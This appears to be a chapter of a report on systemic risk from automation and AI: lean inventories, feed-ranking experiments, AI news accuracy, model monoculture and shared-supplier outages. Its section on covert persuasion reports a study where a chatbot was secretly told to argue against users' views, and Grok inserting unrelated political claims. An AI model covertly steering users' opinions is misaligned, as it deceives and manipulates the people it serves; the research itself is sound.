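Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. He said volumes fell by only 20% during that time because employees handled the rest by hand. This is the company's own flattering account, but world trade did keep moving. Maersk put the cost at $250–300 million.

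United Natural Foods (UNFI) is an American wholesaler that supplies more than 30,000 locations and is the main distributor for Whole Foods supermarkets. On 5 June 2025, it noticed intruders in its network and shut down its systems to contain them, which left it without the software that received customers' orders and sent invoices. It still had food and drivers, but could ship only limited amounts using manual workarounds. Gaps appeared on Whole Foods' shelves within days. UNFI restored its main ordering and invoicing systems in about three weeks.

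UNFI later estimated its lost sales at $350–400 million. It sells about $85 million of goods a day, so it lost between four and five days' worth of sales over those three weeks. Most of the food evidently still reached shops, either handled manually during the outage or sent in larger deliveries afterwards.

Both companies got by because they employed people who could do the work without the usual software, and companies that give this work to agents may no longer employ such people. Timing also mattered. Fresh food can't wait a week in a port as furniture can, and a supermarket's stock of it lasts only a few days. In Perrow's terms, stock loosens the coupling between firms, because a shop with ten days' supply has ten days to find another supplier.

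### Do efficient agents use up the spare stock?

Spare stock costs money every day but is useful only occasionally. Joo and colleagues simulated a lean chain, in which each company below the factory held about one day's spare stock, and a second chain that ordered the way people do in the beer game and held much more. Closing the port raised the lean chain's costs by 19.4%, from 594 to 709, and the heavily stocked chain's by only 2.5%, from 1,336 to 1,370. Even with the port closed, the lean chain's costs were about half the other's. Most of the heavily stocked chain's inventory came from clumsy ordering, so a planned reserve would do better, but the results show why a cost-conscious firm runs lean.

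How much stock is worth holding depends on who pays for a shortage. Let *h* be the daily cost of holding one spare unit and *b* the daily cost of being one unit short. Another unit wastes *h* if the existing stock turns out to be enough, and saves *b* if it doesn't. The two balance when the chance that stock is enough equals

*b* / (*b* + *h*)

In Joo and colleagues' game, each missing unit costs 1.0 a day (*b*) and each unit held in stock costs 0.5 (*h*), so the cheapest policy is to have enough stock about two thirds of the time. If the goods were a medicine and each missing unit also cost patients the equivalent of 8.5 a day, counting that cost would raise *b* to 9.5, and the best policy would be to have enough 95% of the time. An agent that correctly followed an instruction to minimise its owner's costs would still aim for two thirds, and patients would bear the cost of the extra shortages.

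Better forecasts can also shrink reserves. Chen and colleagues' chapter gives a common rule for spare stock, *z* × *σ* × √*L*, where *σ* is the typical daily forecast error, *L* is the delivery time in days, and *z* rises with the level of service the firm wants. A shop that sells 100 cases of water a day, with *σ* = 20, *L* = 4 and *z* = 1.65, keeps 66 spare cases. If an agent halves the forecast error, the shop needs only 33, and on ordinary days it runs out no more often than before. But better forecasts of demand don't make late deliveries less likely, and the shop now has about eight hours of spare stock to cover a delay instead of sixteen, though neither amount would last through an outage like UNFI's.

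The language models tested so far do not obviously keep stocks low. In Joo and colleagues' experiment, the Opus and Sonnet chains held more stock than the cheapest ordering rule in normal conditions. Closing the port without warning added only about 15 to their costs, compared with 55 for the rule under the same customer demand. Firms would probably see the extra stock as waste and train or instruct their agents to reduce it. None of these experiments measured how a real company's reserves change once an agent takes over ordering.

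A firm can still decide to hold stock that its ordering program would never order. Reuters reported in 2021 that after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, Toyota, which made lean production famous, had suppliers hold two to six months' worth of computer chips. When chips ran short in early 2021, Toyota kept building cars while several rivals closed plants. But in September 2021 it had to cut planned global production by about 40%.

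## What happens when automated systems choose what people see?

Failures in the software that chooses what people read are harder to notice than failures in ordering software, which leave shelves empty, because everyone gets a different feed and readers cannot tell what theirs leaves out. The software can do harm in three ways: people may receive wrong information, they may all miss the same thing, or the filters may draw so many readers away from news organisations that those organisations produce less reporting.

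Changing people's feeds has usually had little effect on their political opinions, at least within a few months. AI assistants still make mistakes about the news, and publishers are already getting fewer visits from search engines.

### How software ranks a feed

Feed software starts with a pool of posts that it could show to a particular person. For each post, it predicts how likely that person is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results. If *p*₁ is the predicted chance of the first reaction and *w*₁ is its weight, then

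score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

Suppose the software has to rank two posts, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's angry post about parking charges. A like counts as one point.

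| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts as 2 points | Score if a comment counts as 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Holiday photo** | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| **Parking post** | 8% | 4% | 0.16 | 1.28 |

The posts tie when 0.20 + 0.01*w* = 0.08 + 0.04*w*, which gives *w* = 4. If a comment counts for more than four likes, the parking post comes first, although neither the posts nor the user has changed.

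In January 2018, Facebook said it would favour "meaningful social interactions", aiming for more conversation among friends and family. It gave a like one point and a substantial comment 30, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. After the change, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it attracted comments.

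The weights also affect what people write. People want attention, so they copy whatever the ranking rewards, and *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes how little control this leaves engineers over the outcome. A company can test new weights on existing posts to see which would rise, but the test won't show what people will write once they have learned what the new ranking rewards.

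Companies can also reverse these choices quickly. Starting in 2017, Facebook counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, but by September 2020 it had cut the weight to zero. The *Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active.

### Facebook's ranking fault

Facebook's software is also supposed to lower the scores of posts that outside fact-checkers have rated false. In October 2021, the company's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The software was showing some of these posts to more people instead of suppressing them, and views rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, which drew on an internal report.

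A bug in Facebook's ranking system boosted harmful posts. The bug dated from 2019, but no one noticed its effects until two years later, according to Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022). Engineers could not initially find the cause, and the spikes in harmful posts came and went for months. Business Insider reports that the bug also promoted Russian state media and posts containing nudity and violence, and that engineers fixed it on 11 March 2022.

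The public found out almost three weeks later, and only because The Verge had obtained the report. Facebook had appeared to work normally, and a user who saw a false story could not know that the software should have demoted it. To detect the fault, an outside researcher would have needed to know which posts Facebook meant to demote and how many people saw them. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives some researchers access to this sort of data.

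It is hard to judge how much harm the fault did. According to the internal report, up to half of all feed views were at risk, but that does not mean half of the posts were harmful. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it had found inconsistencies on five occasions and that they had small, temporary effects on its internal measures. Press accounts of the fault all rely on one document, so outsiders can't check either version.

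Facebook's engineers spotted the symptoms but had no explanation for them, even though they had full access to the software. The feed was therefore opaque to its operators as well as its users, although *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) treated the episode as a failure of management.

### Experiments that change the feed

Academics working with Meta ran the largest experiments on feeds around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some users the newest posts first and left others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at Guess's university.

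*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people given a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly over three months.

In another experiment from the same project, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% but also removed more than half of the political news. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, according to Scimex, a science news service, and were no less polarised. A filter that removes bad information can therefore leave people less informed if it also removes good information.

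*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular idea that people become more extreme because their feeds only show them views they share. The typical American Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from sources that shared their politics and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. For three months, the researchers reduced like-minded content from about 54% of the feed to 36% for some of their 23,377 participants. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

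A finding of no measurable effect doesn't rule out a small one. Standard deviations measure how widely people's answers vary, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population past roughly 5% of other people. Politics was also a small part of what participants saw, at about 7% of the typical feed.

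Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that a chronological feed is a poor standard of comparison and that short-term product changes rarely shift settled political attitudes. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues added that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking to reduce misinformation during the election period. The control group may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual, which would make the ranking look less harmful than it normally is.

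#### Experiments on X

Later experiments on Twitter, now X, did not need the platform's cooperation. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets without being told which set each came from. The ranked tweets were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than the recent ones, and they left users with a worse opinion of those opponents.

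Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose for them. This suggests that clicks and replies are a poor measure of what people want to read. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new order may also have favoured tweets readers already agreed with.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues describe a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they read them. For a week during the 2024 presidential campaign, it detected posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party and moved them up or down. About 1,250 people took part. Those who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar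 amount. The shift is small, but it came from a single week, and the experiment did not show how long it lasts.

The clearest evidence that a platform's own ranking affects opinion comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other party did not change.

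Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the ranked feed had introduced people to new accounts, mainly those of conservative activists, and people still followed these accounts after the switch, so the chronological feed kept showing their posts. If so, the 2020 experiments measured what happens when people lose the ranking after years of using it, and their results may be weak evidence of how the ranking affected people in the first place.

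This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effect also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform, before several changes to its software.

The Facebook and X results conflict less than they seem to. Neither the 2020 studies nor Gauthier and colleagues found that a platform's own ranking changed hostility between parties. The 0.12 SD shift on X is also at the limit of what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook, although the shift was in opinions on policy and news, which probably change more easily than party loyalty.

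### How accurate are AI assistants on the news?

An AI assistant writes an answer instead of arranging other people's posts, so it can add errors of its own. In mid-2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters tested the free versions of four assistants for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of such broadcasters. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), they asked 30 questions from audiences in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they rated.

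| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20% of answers, not 45%, and the most common problem was sourcing. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio sketch and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

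The test also created more chances to misattribute something than ordinary use would, because the questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The journalists judged how the assistants had treated work from the journalists' own organisations, and they did not rate answers by human writers for comparison.

The assistants were already improving. In the EBU's comparison of the BBC's results with an earlier BBC test, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Models have advanced a great deal since then, but the EBU still cited the 2025 figures when it called for tighter rules in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

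Newer tests by other organisations are more favourable. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around sensitive subjects such as asylum support. However, some presented old policies or figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

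The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how chatbots and search engines handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. This matters because many more people see the summaries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a Reuters Institute survey in which 57% of people had seen AI answers in search during the past week, while 9% had used AI for news, up from 3% in 2024.

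Users seem to care more about convenience than accuracy. Simon found that 64% chose speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Yet 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. Errors in AI summaries can also damage trust in the original source. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news outlet less if an AI summary of its work contained mistakes.

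### Can a chatbot change opinions covertly?

A company could also distort its assistant's answers on purpose. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once, but a company might distort answers more subtly.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot on 3,160 American voters. They built their own chatbot service and paid people to use it for four weeks so that it became familiar. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those who had used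 the ordinary version had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034). On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion shifted them by 1 point, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

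Covert persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw one.

The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words in sentences about basic income in the covert conversations, compared with 212 in the open ones. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion moved the people who did receive it by about 0.07 standard deviations, still far less than the open conversation did. Participants also became slightly more likely to see the chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it.

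The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those who could have seen one within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.1 SD, although these people may have differed from the rest. In a separate test of an assistant that praised social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained after three weeks.

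These results make secret persuasion by chatbot look harder than many people feared, at least for a company that changes only the model's instructions. A company could also train the model to persuade, or have it argue more often at the risk of detection. The experiment also did not cover search summaries, where an assistant would not have to wait for a subject to come up because the user has already raised it.

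### When everyone misses the same thing

A newspaper that misses a story does limited harm if its rivals print it. If most people rely on a few filters, omissions matter more, because people who discuss the news with each other may all have missed the same story, even if everything they read was true.

The EBU's results hint that assistants fail on the same questions. Leaving aside sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants struggled most with fast-moving or disputed stories, where people most need a second opinion. But these percentages combine all four assistants, so they don't show whether the assistants made the same mistakes or different ones.

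Personalised feeds can also leave out the same things, because the same weights rank them all. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that X would have shown each of several hundred participants in a chronological feed and in a ranked one. News organisations supplied about 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% in the ranked ones. The ranking gave each person a different selection but reduced the share of news for users in general. Some of them may have read the news elsewhere, and the study did not test what they knew.

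Language models may also favour text written by other language models. Walter Laurito and colleagues tested this in *AI–AI Bias* (2025) by asking models to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models consistently favoured the items with machine-written descriptions, generally more strongly than a small group of human raters did. The human comparison matters because the machine-written descriptions might simply have been better.

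The study did not include news articles, and its models are now old. But if assistants also prefer machine-written text when they choose which articles to cite, reporters will have a reason to run their work through a model first. In the rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues, news articles gradually lost facts as a language model repeatedly rewrote them. The preference could therefore spread such losses across many publications at once, although nobody has shown that this is happening.

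### Do AI answers take readers from publishers?

Assistants and search summaries depend on reporting that other organisations pay for. Publishers earn money from visits, through advertising and subscriptions, so an answer that makes a visit unnecessary reduces the income that funds the reporting.

The Pew Research Center's browsing study gives the most direct evidence. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Google disputed Pew's method and its sample of searches. The comparison is imperfect because Google shows summaries mainly for certain kinds of question, and people might have clicked less on those anyway.

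Chatbots also send few readers to other sites. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use both news and search engines less, with the larger drop in search.

News sites are getting fewer visits from search, as Pew's results would predict. According to the EBU, the *Financial Times* said its traffic from search had fallen by 25–30%. The Reuters Institute's media forecast for 2026 cited data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. AI summaries are not the only possible reason, since Google often changes its ranking and some readers have moved to video.

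The effect of a fall in visits depends on what else a publisher sells. Suppose a local paper gets 150,000 visits a month from search and earns 4p from each, or £6,000. Losing a third of those visits would reduce its income by £2,000 a month, which might be the pay of a part-time reporter who covers the council. A national paper with loyal subscribers can absorb a similar percentage loss more easily. Some large publishers, including the *Financial Times* and News Corp, have also sold AI companies the right to use their articles, but a small paper has much less to bargain with.

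AI companies have some reason to keep newsrooms open, because their assistants need current information. But they are likely to spend too little on this, as firms do on safety, because a company that kept a local paper open would also help its competitors.

The loss could also take time to show. If the paper closes, an assistant can still answer questions about the council from old articles and official press releases. The answers may read as well as before, even though no reporter will have been at the meetings to check what the council said.

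## What if many agents share one model or provider?

Many of the agents that trade, order stock or answer questions about the news rely on the same few models and run in the data centres of the same few companies. Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers use the same or very similar models. The term comes from the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

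Agents that share a model or provider can all make the same mistake or all stop working at once. Suppose twenty supermarket chains use one model to order stock. If the model misreads a storm warning, all twenty order too much bottled water at the same time. If the model's provider has an outage, none of them can order anything. Checking orders with a different model might help with the misreading, but it wouldn't help with the outage if both models run in the same data centre.

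### How far do errors cancel out?

A market can cope with traders who are often wrong if they are wrong in different ways. When some overvalue a share and others undervalue it, their trades roughly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the correlation between their errors, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Let *s* be the typical size of one agent's error (its standard deviation). The variance of the sum of *n* errors has *n* terms of *s*², one for each agent, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each agent paired with each other agent. Averaging divides the total by *n*², so the variance of the average error is

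*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding agents shrinks only the second part. The square root gives the typical joint error:

| Correlation *r* | 10 agents | 100 agents | No limit on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% of one agent's error | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A hundred independent agents therefore have a joint error typically a tenth of one agent's. With a correlation of *r* = 0.5, their joint error is about 71% of one agent's, and adding more agents barely reduces it. A group of any size is no more accurate than 1/*r* independent agents, which is two when *r* is 0.5. Even a small correlation matters in a large group, since raising *r* from 0 to 0.1 more than triples the joint error of 100 agents.

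### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different models make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much firms can lower *r* by choosing different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

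Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no published link between the two. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. In 2024, a group led from the University of Edinburgh also estimated that about 6% of the questions in this widely used test, MMLU, contained an error. If two accurate models give the right answer to a question whose answer key is wrong, the test counts it as a shared mistake. This may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

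Another of Kim and colleagues' tests comes closer to measuring *r*. Twenty models scored how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the scores with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. At that level, averaging the scores of all twenty models would reduce the typical error by only 18%. The true correlation is probably lower, because any quirk in the human ratings would count as an error by every model.

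Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When the researchers used one model to grade the rest, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own and so overrated models that were less accurate than itself. A fund that uses a second model to review its trading agent could miss the errors that both models make. The study covers only models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models get far fewer of these questions wrong, but it is unclear whether their remaining errors are more or less alike.

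### How can a better algorithm leave everyone worse off?

Shared judgement can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm either uses its own human evaluators or buys a ranking from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

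An invented example shows the mechanism. Of three candidates, one is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A firm's own panel ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. The algorithm does better, ranking that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time and third 15% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate whenever the shared list ranks that person first or second, which happens 85% of the time. If both use their own panels, the first firm hires the excellent candidate 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm's panel makes a new ranking, which puts the excellent candidate above the remaining poor one 70% of the time. That adds 28 percentage points, for a total of 88%. The second panel is less accurate than the algorithm, but it can correct the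 first panel's mistake, whereas a mistake in the algorithm's list affects both firms.

Each firm still has a reason to buy the algorithm. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate:

| | Rival uses its own panel | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own panel** | 44% | 40.5% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Whatever its rival does, each firm does better with the algorithm. Both therefore buy it, and both end up with 42.5% instead of 44%. Together, they would do best if one used the algorithm and the other used its own panel. That arrangement finds the excellent candidate 91% of the time, but neither firm wants to be the one without the algorithm.

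Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two fairly mild conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate ranked first on either list must still be better, on average, than the one ranked second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first chooses less accurately. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

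The proof does not show that every shared algorithm does this. In the example, the loss disappears once the algorithm puts the excellent candidate first more than 76% of the time. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, though it leaves the question open for other models.

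Average losses can also hide what happens to individual applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, since 20 firms with perfect judgement would all interview the same quarter and turn away the other 75%. The simulation shows that using many different models doesn't give applicants 20 independent chances, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong about the people they rejected. Two of the researchers had argued in an earlier paper that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who do well get several offers and can choose between them.

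The same reasoning could apply whenever firms compete for something only one can have, such as a scarce shipment or an underpriced share. It is of little use for understanding crashes, because it concerns the quality of ordinary decisions.

### Can a large fleet dilute a shared fault?

Insurers and banks usually reduce risk by pooling many separate risks. Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, argue that this fails for agents built on one model. In their theory, the harm that agent *k* does in a given period is

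*L*ₖ = *J* + *ξ*ₖ

where *ξ*ₖ is the agent's own bad luck, with an average of *μ*, and *J* is a shared shock such as a faulty model update. The shock has size *M* with probability *p*, and is otherwise zero. As the fleet grows, the separate bits of bad luck average out to *μ*, but *J* is the same for every agent and stays at full size.

The economists measure risk by the average harm in the worst 5% of periods. If *p* is no more than 5%, those periods include every shock, so in a very large fleet the measure approaches

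*Mp*/0.05 + *μ*

With their illustrative values of *M* = 1, *p* = 0.03 and *μ* = 0.15, this comes to 0.75, compared with an average of 0.18 over all periods. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Adding agents does not reduce it further.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions and inputs. The theory assumes that a shock exists and that it hits the fleet at full strength. It also adds up harm without allowing for anyone to offset it, as other traders did when they traded against Knight Capital's broken program. Nobody knows *p*, because fleet-wide failures are so rare that, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, a whole history may contain one or none. This rarity also makes the danger hard to detect in data, because in a year without a shock the agents' errors look independent and *r* appears to be zero.

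The most important assumption is how many agents share the shock. If the fleet is split equally between four models that fail independently, each with the same 3% chance, the calculation gives about 0.43 instead of 0.75. Using several models therefore reduces the risk considerably if they fail separately, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that they sometimes won't. For example, two models from different companies might have been trained on the same false document.

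Using different models may not be enough either if agents react to each other. In another version of the theory, the agents share no shock, but each one's harm includes a fraction *λ* of the others' average harm. The fleet's average harm is then *μ*/(1 − *λ*), which has the same form as the feedback formula for a falling market. Nagaraj and Lee assume that *λ* is 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. Average harm then rises from 0.17 to 0.38 under stress, even if every agent runs on a different model.

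This result holds only if *λ* rises in a crisis, which the economists call a conjecture. The AI herding experiments show that instructions can change how much agents follow others, but nobody has tested whether stress does. If stress has no such effect, reactions between agents enlarge any existing common shock but don't create a new one in a large fleet.

### What happens when a shared supplier fails?

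Two large outages show how a single fault can stop many organisations that have no other connection. Neither involved language-model agents.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update referred to a 21st input when CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20, so the software read memory it should not have and crashed Windows. An automated check had passed the update. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them one at a time.

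Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But large organisations are the main buyers of this kind of software, so they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A supplier's share of all computers can therefore be a poor guide to how much depends on that supplier.

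CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. If it had started with 1% of them, the same fault might have crashed about 85,000 computers, and engineers could have stopped the release at that point. The company later promised to release such updates in stages. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, a staged release reduces the share of the fleet that a shock can reach, even though every customer still uses the same product. But it delays urgent security fixes for the customers who receive them last.

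The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, on 19 and 20 October 2025 began when two automated processes made conflicting changes to network records. Other computers used these records to find DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services rely. One process ran unusually slowly and installed an old set of addresses over a newer set from the other process. The second process then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, although it was now in use, which left the database with no address.

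The automation could not repair this, so engineers restored the records by hand after more than two hours. By then the fault had spread to other AWS services, and full recovery took about 15 hours from the start. The fault was in Virginia, but it caused problems for Snapchat, Signal, the payment app Venmo and British customers of Lloyds Bank. The AWS failure fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents better than CrowdStrike's does, because the harm came from the timing of processes that were each doing their usual job, whereas CrowdStrike's failure started with one bad file.

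#### The outages of November 2026

Outages that occur close together can have separate causes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes seven outages in the US between 11 and 17 November. They affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The aviation fault grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours.

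The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its own to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI agents were not responsible. Unrelated failures also cluster by chance. If noticeable outages happened independently and averaged two a week, about one year in five would include a week with seven or more. Nobody has a reliable figure for the real average, and once a run of outages is in the news, reporters are more likely to mention smaller ones.

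There may be one indirect connection. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some NSA systems had not restarted properly after staff patched security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. AI tools had helped to find those flaws, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. When many organisations use the same software, they all have to patch it at the same time, and a hurried patch can cause an outage. This probably explains the NSA's trouble, but there is no evidence that it explains the other outages.

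### How concentrated are the suppliers?

British financial firms increasingly buy the AI they depend on most. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly material. The share of highly material systems from outside suppliers was 35% two years earlier, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

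The rise is less significant than it looks because firms rated only about 7% of their systems highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, though the number of such systems grew. The share also depends heavily on a few large companies, since the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total.

Cloud provision appears more concentrated than model provision, although the two surveys that support this comparison had different respondents. According to DIGIT, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the 2024 survey, the top three providers in each category accounted for 73% of cloud provision, 44% of models and 33% of data, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

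A count of relationships can understate dependence. A bank with contracts at two cloud companies has two relationships, even if it could not move its payment system from one to the other. A bank that buys fraud detection from one company and customer service software from another may seem to have two suppliers, but both products could run on the same model in the same data centre. Banks may not know when products share a model or data centre. Wraight reports that only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build, and that 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the seller.

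Forty percent of the firms are already highly or severely worried about dependence on critical third parties (outside suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms at once), and 63% expect to be within one to three years. The Treasury has designated the British or European arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical, which places them under regulators' supervision.

### Why share at all?

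Large suppliers are often better at security and maintenance than their customers. They can afford specialists, watch for attacks on thousands of clients and fix a flaw once for all of them. They can also spread data across several countries. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let public bodies store data in foreign clouds, which then kept copies out of reach of missiles.

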